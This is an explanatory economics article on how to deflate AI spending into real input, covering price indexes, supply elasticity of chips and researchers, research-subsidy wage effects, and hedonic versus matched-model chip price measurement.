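# Measuring real investment in AI when demand raises the prices of chips and researchers

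## Why does AI spending not measure the amount of AI input?

Developing artificial intelligence (AI) takes computer chips, buildings to house them, electricity to run them, and researchers. Company accounts and news reports usually give these inputs as a sum of money. Spending is quantity multiplied by price, so AI spending can rise because companies use more chips and researchers, or because each chip and researcher costs more.

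An imaginary laboratory spends $100 million a year, with $60 million going to chip rental and $40 million to researchers. A year later, its budget has doubled and it splits the money in the same proportions, but chip rents and salaries have both risen by half.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100 million | $200 million | +100% |
| Rent of one chip for one hour | $2 | $3 | +50% |
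| Chip-hours rented | 30 million | 40 million | +33% |
| Salary of one researcher | $400,000 | $600,000 | +50% |
| Researchers employed | 100 | 133 | +33% |

The laboratory spends twice as much but gets a third more input. Half of the extra $100 million covers the higher prices of the chips and people it already had, so only the other half buys more input.

Economists call the money paid at the prices of the day *nominal spending*. *Real investment* is the volume of inputs bought, after removing the change in prices. Here it covers rented machines and hired people as well as equipment that a company owns. Real investment is calculated by dividing nominal spending by a *deflator*, a price index that equals 1 in the starting year. In the example, the laboratory's nominal spending doubled and its deflator reached 1.5 in the second year, so its real investment was 2 divided by 1.5, or about 1.33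 times its first-year level.

The calculation is this simple only because both prices rose at the same rate. If chip rents had risen by half while salaries stayed the same, the same $200 million would have paid for a third more chip-hours and twice as many researchers. The overall increase would then depend on the weight given to each input. The laboratory's inputs would have grown by 60 percent if valued at the first year's prices and by 54 percent if valued at the second year's. Statisticians often average the two figures in such cases.

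### Counting better chips as more chips

The example also assumes that an hour of chip time is the same thing in both years. AI chips improve quickly, so a count of chips misses much of what buyers gain. *Quality adjustment* counts a better chip, or a more productive worker, as more units of input. Government statisticians have long done this for household goods. In the Consumer Price Index, according to a June 2026 post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, the price of a machine with the features of a standard 2005 computer fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. Most people bought better computers rather than paying three-quarters less, and by this measure a fixed sum bought about four times as much computer in 2018 as in 2005.

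The work done by AI chips is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and training a large AI model takes an enormous number of them. *FLOP per dollar* is the number of these operations that one dollar buys. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* put the rent of an A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, at about a dollar an hour, and its speed at about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. At 3,600 seconds an hour, a dollar bought roughly 3.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. If the rent rose to $1.50, a dollar would buy 2.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, a third less, even though the chip was just as fast. FLOP per dollar depends on both the technology and the state of the market, so a change in it does not show which of them changed.

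Another common unit is the *H100-equivalent*, which expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. Analysts use it to add up the capacity of old and new chips.

### What the money buys

Much AI spending goes on *compute*, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses to mean specialized chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. Compute is the main input of a frontier AI laboratory. Most of its other inputs are the people who design the models, run the experiments and write the software around them.

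The prices of chips, electricity and researchers don't necessarily move together. For example, electricity can become more expensive in a year when chips become cheaper. Higher salaries are also hard to interpret, because a company that pays more per researcher may have hired more able people or may be paying more for the same ability. Quality adjustment would count the higher pay as additional input only in the first case.

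Spending totals also differ in what they cover. Laboratories use compute to serve customers as well as to do research, so a total for compute includes chips that answer users' questions and contribute little to the next model. It leaves out researchers. Anyone deflating a figure for "AI spending" first has to know which inputs it includes, because a price index for chips doesn't measure changes in the cost of engineers.

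### Two meanings of "real"

Economists call a sum of money "real" once they have divided it by a price index, whichever index they use. For AI, there are two natural choices. A *general deflator*, such as the Consumer Price Index or the gross domestic product (GDP) deflator, measures prices across the whole economy. An *input-specific deflator* measures only the prices of the inputs being studied, here chips or researchers.

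Suppose that prices in general rose by 3 percent during the laboratory's year. With the general deflator, its real spending grew by 94 percent (2 divided by 1.03). With the input-specific deflator, its real investment grew by 33 percent. Both calculations are right. The 94 percent measures how much more of other goods and services the money could have bought, and so what the laboratory's backers gave up. The 33 percent measures how many more chips and researchers it obtained. The two are tied together by the price of AI inputs relative to everything else, which rose by 46 percent (1.5 divided by 1.03):

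growth in sacrifice = growth in inputs × growth in relative price

1.94 = 1.33 × 1.46

This distinction is much older than the AI boom. De Long and Summers (1992), in *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth*, separated "investment effort", meaning the consumption that a country forgoes, from the buildings it constructs and the equipment it puts to work. The distinction mattered because the real price of equipment differed between countries by as much as a factor of four. In the decades after the Second World War, the same forgone consumption bought three times as much machinery in Japan as in Argentina, a difference that a comparison of investment effort would have missed.

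De Long and Summers then found that countries that installed a lot of equipment grew faster, whether they had saved a great deal or had simply faced low equipment prices. We would expect this if machines raise output regardless of how much a country gave up to get them. The evidence is a correlation across at most 61 countries, and fast growth may itself lead firms to buy machines, so it cannot settle how much growth the equipment caused. The case for measuring the amount of equipment separately from the sacrifice made to get it does not depend on how much growth the equipment caused.

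The right deflator for AI spending depends on the question. A finance ministry measuring how much of national income AI absorbs needs the general deflator, as does an investor comparing AI with other uses of the same money. Someone who wants to know how large a model the industry can train, or how many experiments it can run, needs the input-specific deflator. If the general deflator shows that "real AI investment" rose by 94 percent, a reader will probably picture 94 percent more chips, which in the example is nearly three times the true increase.

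Spending can also understate growth in AI input. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that nominal spending on AI compute in the United States grew by over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw computing capacity grew by over 200 percent a year. Spending therefore multiplied by about 2.4 each year and capacity by about 3, which, taken at face value, implies that the price of a unit of capacity fell by around a fifth a year. Estimating the growth of computing power from spending alone would have given too low a figure, and dividing spending by the Consumer Price Index would have lowered it further.

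Korinek and McKelvey also give a much larger number, growth of over 2,000 percent a year in quality-adjusted AI output. This number includes improvements in algorithms, which get more out of each FLOP, so it measures what the industry produces and would greatly overstate growth in the chips and researchers going in.

### Why the price of a chip changes

The price of computing fell by a fifth a year, but it might have fallen faster if fewer buyers had been competing for chips. To judge whether demand kept prices higher, one has to separate three causes of a price change.

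Better technology can lower the price of computing even when the price of a chip goes up. If a new chip does twice the work of the old one and costs 20 percent more, each FLOP costs 40 percent less. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that performance per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

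The second cause is higher production cost. A chip may need more expensive memory or a manufacturing process with more steps. Its price then rises because making it takes more labour, materials and machine time, even if the seller makes no more profit than before.

Prices can also rise with no change in the chip or in the cost of making it. When buyers want more chips than existing factories can make, the price rises until some of them drop out. A *scarcity rent* is the part of a price above what was needed to bring the input into use. Market power has a similar effect because a seller with few rivals can keep its price well above cost. A shortage tends to ease as new factories open, but market power can last as long as buyers have no alternative.

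All three can affect a single price. For example, a $20,000 chip might have a successor that does twice as much work. The successor costs $4,000 more to make, and scarcity adds another $8,000, so it sells for $32,000. Because the price has risen by a factor of 1.6, FLOP per dollar has risen by only 25 percent. A forecaster who mistook that 25 percent for the rate of technical progress would badly underestimate that progress. If the shortage then ended and the price dropped to $24,000, FLOP per dollar would jump by a third with no new invention.

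The split between cost and scarcity does not affect a count of what a laboratory obtained this year, because the money bought fewer chips either way. It does matter for forecasts, since a shortage can pass in a few years while a better design stays available. It also affects whether a general deflator measures what society gives up. The laboratory gives up the full $32,000, but the $8,000 of scarcity rent passes to the chip's seller, whose owners can spend it on something else. Society gives up only the resources that went into making the chip.

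Prices also don't always reflect scarcity. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, companies with budgets in the billions still had to wait months or years for large orders of compute at the start of 2024. When sellers make buyers wait instead of raising prices, a price index understates how hard chips are to get.

### How the question arose in AI forecasting

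These distinctions entered the debate about AI's future through forecasts that multiply dollars by FLOP per dollar. The best-known example, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The estimate depends on how fast the inputs to AI grow. For chip research, Davidson states that the forecast concerns "the growth of quality adjusted R&D inputs", and doubts that the field could make good use of a sudden, large increase in funding. The longer *Takeoff speeds report* treats dollars spent on FLOP as something like the number of chips in the world, and FLOP per dollar as FLOP per chip. Davidson reasons that once the world recognizes AI's value, computing will be limited by how fast companies can design and manufacture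 chips rather than by what buyers are willing to pay. The report acknowledges that it ignores how such demand would raise the price of a chip of fixed quality. Yet it also fits its estimates of past research productivity to dollars adjusted for general inflation, so the same forecast uses both meanings of "real". A later forecasting model, *GATE* (2025), adds adjustment costs that make it more expensive to expand computing capacity rapidly. Davidson had left this issue open, noting in a footnote that heavy demand could push chip prices back up "somewhat", by an amount that would depend on how quickly production could grow.

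## How does extra demand divide between higher prices and more inputs?

How much heavy demand raises chip prices depends on how many more chips suppliers deliver when prices rise. Economists measure this with the *supply elasticity*, the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 2, suppliers deliver about 2 percent more chips when the price rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is zero, they deliver no more chips at any price, so extra spending only raises the price of existing chips.

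The split between price and quantity follows from two equations. Spending S equals price P times quantity Q:

S = P × Q

If the elasticity has the same value e at every price, the quantity supplied is proportional to P<sup>e</sup>. Substituting this for Q makes S proportional to P × P<sup>e</sup>, which is P<sup>1+e</sup>. Solving for the price, and then for the quantity, gives:

price grows as S<sup>1/(1+e)</sup>

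quantity grows as S<sup>e/(1+e)</sup>

The two exponents add up to 1. For small changes, they are the shares of the extra spending that go to higher prices and to more inputs. When e is 1, a 10 percent rise in spending raises price and quantity by about 5 percent each. When e is 3, a quarter of the rise goes to higher prices and the rest buys more inputs.

Large increases in spending make the differences much wider. The table shows what happens when spending rises tenfold, and how much spending would have to rise to double the input.

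| Supply elasticity | Input after a tenfold rise in spending | Price after a tenfold rise in spending | Spending needed to double the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 10 times | no sum is enough |
| 0.5 | 2.15 times | 4.64 times | 8 times |
| 1 | 3.16 times | 3.16 times | 4 times |
| 3 | 5.62 times | 1.78 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | 1 times | 2 times |

Doubling the quantity of inputs is so expensive because buyers pay the higher price on every unit, including the ones they would have bought anyway. For the imaginary laboratory, prices rose by half and the quantity of inputs rose by a third. If the whole market had moved the same way, the supply elasticity would have been about 0.7.

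The formula assumes that only demand has changed, but better chip designs also lower the price of computing. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for the United States combine the two effects. Spending multiplied by 2.4 in a year and capacity by 3, so the price of a unit of capacity fell by 20 percent. If the elasticity were 1, suppliers would have been willing to provide 3.75 times as much capacity at the old price, and the price would have fallen by 48 percent had spending stayed level. With an elasticity of 3, it would have fallen by 36 percent. Both elasticities are assumptions, and the estimated fall depends heavily on which one is used.

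### Why supply responds slowly

The elasticity depends on how long suppliers have had to respond. In the first months after a jump in demand, a chip maker can run its machines for more hours and sell what it has in stock, but a new factory takes years to build and equip. Training scientists and engineers takes even longer. Paul Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, counts four years for a first degree and another four to eight for a doctorate.

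Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 in the first year of a boom and 3 after ten years. A tenfold rise in spending at first buys 2.15 times the input at 4.64 times the price. If spending then stays at its new level, it eventually buys 5.62 times the original input, and the price falls by more than 60 percent from its peak. Using the first-year elasticity for a long-run forecast would therefore badly underestimate how much input the money buys, while using the ten-year elasticity for next year's forecast would overestimate it. If spending keeps growing fast, the market may never reach this long-run outcome, because new orders keep arriving before suppliers have caught up with earlier ones.

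Suppliers also have to believe that the demand will last before they add capacity. A factory that takes three years to build is a bad investment if the boom ends in two, so a temporary surge can leave prices high and capacity almost unchanged.

### When list prices don't show the shortage

Sellers can also make customers wait, as chip sellers were doing at the start of 2024. If customers' budgets double while a seller keeps its price and output the same, half of the orders go unfilled. Recorded spending and the price index don't change, and the shortage shows up only in the backlog of orders.

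Governments can have the same effect on price data. The Nixon administration controlled American prices from August 1971 to April 1974, so economists who study equipment prices from that period have to account for the controls separately.

Long contracts also delay the effect of higher demand on average prices. Suppose customers rent 80 percent of chip-hours under old contracts at $2 each and the rest at the current price of $3. The average price is then $2.20. Dividing the year's total spending by that average gives the number of chip-hours bought, but a laboratory planning to expand needs the $3 price, because that is what each additional chip-hour will cost.

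### Research money and scientists' pay

Governments have been raising demand for researchers for decades, so research funding is a useful precedent. Romer starts from the identity above, in which spending on research equals the number of scientists and engineers multiplied by their average wage. A subsidy lets a single firm hire more people, but if the total number of scientists is fixed, firms as a whole can't hire more, and the subsidy raises pay instead.

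Economists had long worried that firms would take a subsidy and cut their own research budgets, or relabel other spending as research. Romer's argument holds even if neither happens. Every subsidy dollar could add a full dollar to research spending, and all of it could still go into higher wages. Romer estimates that spending another one percent of American GDP on research, then about $100 billion a year, would have required some 500,000 additional people at existing prices. This assumes that employing and equipping each worker would have cost $200,000.

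The best-known evidence comes from Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), which compared federal spending on research and development (R&D) with the wages that scientific workers reported in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Most R&D spending is salaries, and Goolsbee found that the supply of research workers was quite inelastic, so a significant fraction of any increase in spending went into higher wages. During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal R&D spending as a share of GDP rose by 11 percent. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 percent.

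If total spending on these two groups had also risen by 11 percent, the formula would give supply elasticities of about 0.7 for physicists and 1.1 for aeronautical engineers. These estimates are rough because private firms also employed physicists, and the defence programmes that hired them may have grown faster than federal research as a whole.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of R&D policy may be 30 to 50 percent too high. For example, if a study reports that a programme raised research by 15 percent, the true increase would be between 10 and 11.5 percent. In the formula, this corresponds to an elasticity between 2 and about 3.3 for research as a whole, well above the rough figures for physicists and aeronautical engineers. A higher elasticity for research as a whole is plausible because total research spending also covers equipment and occupations that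 the defence build-up hardly touched. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) said that most of the federal money had gone into higher salaries, but an overestimate of 30 to 50 percent implies that only about a quarter to a third was lost this way.

The same article reports that over the years Goolsbee studied, 1968 to 1994, federal spending raised the pay of aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such increase. This difference makes it less likely that Goolsbee was picking up a general rise in engineers' pay that happened to coincide with higher federal spending. Part of the cost fell on employers without federal contracts, such as a computer manufacturer that had to pay its electrical engineers more and could afford less research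 of its own.

Later studies of business research found effects in the same direction, though of different sizes. *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* (Wolff and Reinthaler, 2008) found that subsidies raised spending on business research by roughly 20 percent more than they raised research employment. If wages explain the whole gap, the elasticity is about 5. *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012) followed Dutch firms from 1997 to 2004 as the government changed its tax support for research wages. A 10 percent increase in the fraction of the wage that the scheme covered raised research wages by about 2 percent at first and 2.4 percent in the long run. If higher wages gradually brought in more researchers, the effect should have faded with time, but it did not. However, Lokshin and Mohnen modelled how a firm and its workers share the benefit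 of a subsidy, and workers can keep their share even after the national supply of researchers has grown.

Many evaluations of research subsidies would miss these wage effects because they compare firms that received support with firms that did not, and a shortage of scientists raises wages at both. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, explains that the usual statistical controls for each year absorb a wage increase that all firms share. Such a study can correctly show that subsidized firms spent more than unsubsidized firms, but it gives little evidence of how much the country's research grew.

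### Did the money buy better people?

Some of the extra pay may have bought greater ability, which would count as more input after adjusting for quality. If that explained a third of the 6.2 percent rise for physicists, the price of hiring a physicist of the same ability would have risen by only about 4 percent.

The timing of the defence build-up limits how much this can explain. Four years is hardly long enough to train a new physicist, so most of those working in 1984 must already have been physicists in 1980. Some able people could have moved in from related occupations or stayed when they would otherwise have left. But a boom also draws in less experienced people, who lower the average wage and make the price increase look smaller than it was. An occupation's average pay can't separate these effects. Wage records that followed the same people from year to year would separate them better,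 though they would still mix price increases with the value of added experience.

### More money or more scientists?

Romer concluded that governments should subsidize the supply of scientists and engineers instead of the demand for them. He argued that American universities responded poorly to the job market. Between 1981 and 1995, personal computers and then the internet created new work for programmers, but the annual number of first degrees in computer science rose and then fell back to about where it had begun. More students wanted to study science than universities let through. Among white students, 12 percent of entrants intended to major in the natural sciences, and 8 percent of graduates had done so. For engineering, the figures were 9 percent and 5 percent.

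Romer attributes part of this loss to the universities' internal politics. A department with a fixed number of teachers has little reason to welcome more students, and strict grading keeps them away. At a sample of selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 85 percent in English. Students also had little information about wages. When Romer's assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, none provided figures, while seven of ten business schools included such figures in the application packet. Romer proposed paying universities to train more science undergraduates, testing what those students had learned, and funding a new type of graduate fellowship.

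Foreign students responded much more strongly than American students did. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American citizens earning doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering each year rose from about 8,000 to around 10,000, while the number of noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. People from abroad therefore took most of the places that American universities added. These figures don't cleanly measure how supply responds to wages, because job prospects for new doctorates were getting worse for much of the period.

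The number of researchers can grow a lot over several decades. Van Reenen reports that the United States had 5.3 researchers per thousand employees in 1981 and 9.2 in 2017. In South Korea, the figure rose from 6.3 in 2001 to 15.3 in 2018. Van Reenen thinks the supply of research workers is unlikely to be completely fixed, especially given immigration, but could be hard to expand in the short run.

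Rapid growth in research funding can cause problems when careers can't adjust as quickly, as happened when the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic biological research. A coalition in Congress wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the government did it in five, between 1998 and 2003, which required growth of about 15 percent a year. It then held the budget roughly flat in dollars. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the acceleration and the sudden slowdown created substantial adjustment problems.

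When a funding agency offers more and larger grants, researchers write more proposals and do more research. When it then cuts the number of awards, they stay at first and each submit more applications, which overloads the review system. If research costs rise by 3 percent a year, a flat budget loses about 14 percent of its purchasing power in five years. Young scientists who began training during the boom can finish after it has ended. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend choosing a target for research spending as a share of GDP and approaching it smoothly, with temporary "bridge funding" to protect laboratories from sudden changes.

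### The dispute over equipment prices

Evidence about scientists covers only part of an AI laboratory's spending. The usual test for machines has been the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. The credit raises demand for equipment, and if supply is inelastic, sellers raise their prices and keep some of the benefit.

Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, found that a 10 percent investment tax credit in the United States raised equipment prices by 3.5 to 7 percent for several years. At the upper end, a machine that had cost $100 would cost $107, or $96.30 after the credit, so the buyer would save $3.70 instead of $10. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs and little competition from imports, and the wages of workers who made the equipment also rose. Goolsbee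 estimated a short-run supply elasticity of around 1, which is the middle row of the table above.

Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, disagreed. They reasoned that if firms can buy machines anywhere in the world, a tax credit in one country should hardly affect the price, because a small price rise would bring in imports. They compared the dollar prices of equipment in 12 industrial countries from 1971 to 1992. Outside the United States, prices in one country moved almost one for one with prices in another. Changes in a country's tax treatment of equipment between 1981 and 1992 had no detectable effect on the price its firms paid.

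Hassett and Hubbard then reanalyzed Goolsbee's American data, which cover 22 types of equipment. They reproduced his result when they compared the level of prices with the level of the tax incentive. But two series that each drift over several decades often appear related even when neither affects the other. When Hassett and Hubbard compared year-to-year changes instead, the estimated tax effect, which is negative if tax incentives raise prices, shrank from -0.190 to -0.001.

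They also questioned whether Goolsbee's result was plausible. They calculated that a 10 percent credit would raise American demand for equipment by about 6 percent. Since the United States accounted for around 21 percent of world investment, world demand would rise by about 1.2 percent. For that to raise prices by 7 percent, the world supply elasticity would have to be below 0.2, far lower than Goolsbee's own estimate of about 1.

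Hassett and Hubbard's evidence is weakest for computers, the equipment most relevant to AI. American equipment prices did not follow foreign ones closely, possibly because only the American index adjusted for improvements in computer quality. For office and computing machinery, their estimate of the tax effect in year-to-year changes is close to zero, but its standard error is 0.44, several times larger than for most other types of equipment, so the true effect could be substantial in either direction.

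Others have since sided with Hassett and Hubbard on ordinary equipment, for partly different reasons. Whelan (2000), in *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices*, found that investment incentives tended to coincide with changes in equipment makers' costs, and that incentives had no relationship with prices after controlling for those costs. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, replicated Goolsbee's finding with the data available in the 1990s, but the price effect mostly vanished when they used revised data for 1959 to 2009.

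House and colleagues also found that a subsidy worth one percent of the purchase price raised equipment purchases by 1.8 to 2 percent, but raised American production by only about 1.1 percent. Imports supplied much of the difference. The value of imported equipment rose from less than 5 percent of American equipment investment in 1967 to more than 50 percent in 2015. For buildings and other structures, which a country can't import, House and colleagues did find evidence that subsidies raised prices, although the size of the effect varied with the method. Both findings are relevant to AI because a data centre contains both equipment and structures.

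House and colleagues left computers and software out of their equipment estimates because technology had changed the prices of both so dramatically. The best evidence that equipment supply is elastic therefore omits the category closest to AI chips.

A price increase can also be a misleading guide to the supply elasticity when a subsidy is temporary. If a 10 percent subsidy for buildings expires in December, nearly every firm would want to build before the deadline, because a building lasts for decades and a firm loses almost nothing by starting it a few months early. The rush stops only when the cost of building now has risen by about as much as the subsidy is worth. House and Shapiro, in *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives*, show that this holds for sufficiently long-lived goods whatever the supply elasticity. Some of the cost may also arise inside the buyer's own business, such as disruption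 while it installs new equipment, and the seller's price does not include that. Economists therefore have to infer the elasticity from how much firms bought.

### One country's supply and the world's

The evidence on equipment mostly concerns a single country buying from a world market. Such a country can get more machines in two ways: the world's factories can make more, or buyers elsewhere can make do with less. The elasticity that it faces is therefore higher than the elasticity of world production:

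elasticity facing one country = (e + (1 − s) × d) / s

Here e is the world supply elasticity, s is the country's share of world purchases, and d is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent. Take a country with 21 percent of world purchases and a world supply elasticity of 1. If other buyers don't cut back, the country faces a supply elasticity of 4.8. If d is 1, it faces an elasticity of 8.5. When other buyers don't cut back, a 10 percent rise in the country's spending raises the price by less than 2 percent. If every country raised its spending by 10 percent at the same time, the price would rise by about 5 percent.

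A worldwide boom could therefore raise prices a lot even if one country's tax credit raises them only a little. The equipment studies thus offer less reassurance about AI chips, which companies in many countries want at once. Similarly, the United States can hire researchers from abroad, but this doesn't increase the number of researchers worldwide.

The AI industry can still draw chips and some engineers away from other users, such as makers of phones and games consoles. The same formula applies if s is AI's share of the market. If e and d are both 1, an AI industry that takes a tenth of the chips faces a supply elasticity of 19, and can expand with little effect on the price. The elasticity falls to 3 if AI takes half of the chips, and to 1 if it takes all of them. As a boom goes on, new factories raise the elasticity, but it falls as AI outbids other buyers and its share of the market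 grows.

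## How is a chip's price separated from its quality?

The supply elasticity relates the quantity of chips to their price, so estimating it requires a price for chips of constant quality. Price lists don't provide one, because a new chip usually does more than the chip it replaces.

Statisticians separate price changes from quality changes in two main ways. A *matched-model index* tracks the prices of the same chip models over time. A *hedonic index* uses a statistical model to estimate how much buyers pay for speed, memory and other features, then measures the price change that those features don't explain. The two methods can give very different results from the same price list.

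### Following the same model

To build a matched-model index, a statistician lists the models on sale in both periods, calculates each one's price change, and averages the changes. Comparing each model only with itself keeps quality constant. The index excludes models on sale in only one of the periods.

Suppose chip A is the only chip on the market in the first year. In the second year, its maker keeps A's price the same and launches chip B, which is twice as fast and costs a fifth more.

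| | Chip A, first year | Chip A, second year | Chip B, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Speed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Price per unit of speed | $100 | $100 | $60 |

Only chip A was on sale in both years, and its price stayed the same, so the matched-model index shows no change. But a buyer who switches to chip B pays 40 percent less for each unit of speed.

The method works well when competition pushes down the prices of old models. If the maker had cut chip A to $6,000 to keep it attractive next to chip B, the index would have recorded the full 40 percent. *Computer Processors and Peripherals* (Gordon 1990) gives two reasons why this may not happen. The maker may discount the old model but still report its list price, or it may keep charging the old price and let sales fall.

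### Estimating the value of speed

A hedonic index comes from a regression, which fits an equation to the prices of many chips. With speed as the only feature, the equation is:

ln P = a + b × ln S + δ × D

P is the price of a chip, S is its speed, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is 0 for prices from the first year and 1 for prices from the second. The coefficient b is the percentage by which the price rises when a chip is 1 percent faster, and a sets the general level of prices. The time effect, δ, measures how much prices changed between the two years for chips of the same speed. As a proportion, this change in the constant-quality price is e<sup>δ</sup> − 1. A fuller equation adds terms for memory, power consumption and other features.

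Two chips are too few to estimate b reliably, so suppose a larger sample gives b = 1, which means price is proportional to speed. The regression then compares the average price per unit of speed in the two years. This average was $100 in the first year and about $77 (the geometric mean of $100 and $60) in the second, so the constant-quality price fell by 22.5 percent.

This calculation gives chip A as much weight as chip B in the second year, even if hardly anyone still buys A. If B accounts for 90 percent of spending, weighting each chip by its share of spending gives a fall of 37 percent. A statistician without sales figures could use only the prices of newly launched chips, which gives a fall of 40 percent. The last column below shows what each method implies if total spending on chips rises from $10 million to $24 million.

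| Method | Change in constant-quality price | Real investment in second year, relative to first |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model | 0% | 2.4 times |
| Hedonic, all prices weighted equally | −22.5% | 3.1 times |
| Hedonic, weighted by spending | −37% | 3.8 times |
| Hedonic, launch prices only | −40% | 4 times |

The hedonic index also depends on the value of b. In the second year, doubling the speed adds only 20 percent to the price, so a regression on just the three prices in the example would give a b of 0.26 and a time effect of zero, the same result as the matched-model index. A hedonic index can capture the arrival of better chips only if the value of speed can be estimated from the sample.

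Statistical agencies often combine the two methods. They track the prices of the same models for as long as possible and use a regression when a new model replaces an old one. *The Role of Hedonic Methods in Measuring Real GDP* (Wasshausen and Moulton, 2006) gives the example of a $1,000 laptop whose maker replaces it with a slightly faster one at $1,200. If the regression values the extra speed at $350, the new laptop's adjusted price is $850, which is 15 percent below the old laptop's price.

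### Linking the years

Few chip models stay on the market for long, so statisticians usually compare adjacent years and multiply the results together, which they call *chaining*. If prices fall by 20 percent in one year and 30 percent in the next, a chained index goes from 100 to 80 and then to 56. Running a separate regression for each pair of years also means the estimated value of speed can change over time.

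Chips and other inputs are combined by weighting each by its price. In the earlier example, where a laboratory's chip rents rose but its salaries stayed the same, inputs grew by 60 percent at the first year's prices and by 54 percent at the second year's. The *Fisher index* is the geometric mean of the two, about 57 percent.

Price weights matter a lot for computers because computer prices fall so fast. Valuing today's computers at the high prices of several years ago exaggerates their contribution to growth. *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (Landefeld and Grimm, 2000) reports that replacing fixed weights with a chained Fisher index lowered measured American growth during the 1991–1995 expansion by half a percentage point a year. Falling computer prices accounted for roughly three-fifths of that revision.

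### How computers entered the national accounts

Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, had no usable price index for computers and assumed that their price never changed. A new computer that cost as much as its predecessor therefore counted as the same amount of investment, no matter how much faster it was.

Gregory Chow used hedonic methods at IBM in the 1960s and found that computer prices fell by more than 20 percent a year between 1960 and 1965, according to Jorgenson's *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*. *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021) describes how BEA later worked with IBM, then the dominant computer maker, to build price indexes for processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. They used hedonic regressions to estimate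 the value of features such as speed and memory, then used those estimates to calculate base-year prices for models that nobody sold that year. The indexes covered 1972 to 1984, and BEA eventually extended them back to 1959.

Edward Denison, who had run the national accounts at BEA from 1979 to 1982, sharply attacked the change, and the bureau's director, Allan Young, defended it. In the late 1990s, critics suspected that hedonic indexes were inflating American growth. Between 1995 and 1999, BEA's price index for personal computers fell by 33 percent a year, while the average price of a machine fell by only about 8 percent a year.

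Landefeld and Grimm answered the critics with a matched-model index that other researchers had built from quarterly prices and sales. In that index, desktop computer prices fell by 30.6 percent a year from late 1994 to late 1998, compared with 31.0 percent in a hedonic index built from the same data. Notebook prices fell by 24.6 percent a year in the matched-model index and 26.3 percent in the hedonic index. The two methods gave similar results because sellers cut the prices of older computers whenever a new generation of processors arrived.

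Price indexes that span decades also show very large declines. Gordon's index for computer processors fell by a factor of more than 1,300 between 1951 and 1984, or about 20 percent a year. Wasshausen and Moulton report that BEA's index for computers and related equipment fell by 16.9 percent a year from 1959 to 2005.

### The dispute over microprocessors

Matched-model and hedonic indexes for microprocessors, the main processing chips in ordinary computers, began to diverge after Intel changed its pricing. Intel, which dominated this market, cut the list price of every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did so for only about 60 percent of the chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012.

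These figures come from Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), who argue in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the change made the official Producer Price Index misleading. The index uses the matched-model method, so it missed most of the gain from better new chips once Intel held the prices of old chips steady, as in the example of chips A and B.

Intel may have charged its list prices, so that old chips became poor value and sold less, or it may have given large customers growing discounts that never appeared on the list. Nobody outside Intel had the data to tell which. In either case, list prices near a chip's launch are a better guide than later ones, so Byrne and colleagues used only each chip's first four quarters of prices.

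Byrne and colleagues collected Intel's list prices for desktop chips introduced between 2000 and 2013. They matched 177 models to test results from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which measure how quickly a computer completes standard tasks. They then ran a hedonic regression for each pair of adjacent years, with the SPEC score as the only measure of quality. They also ran regressions that used technical features instead of the score, such as the number of processing cores and the clock speed (the number of basic steps a chip takes each second).

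| Average annual price change | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer Price Index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC scores | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, technical features | −41% | −18% | −14% |

The two hedonic indexes differ because clock speeds stopped rising after 2004, when chips began to overheat. Intel kept improving performance by adding cores and redesigning them. The regression with technical features largely missed these gains and implied that chip quality did not improve between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising.

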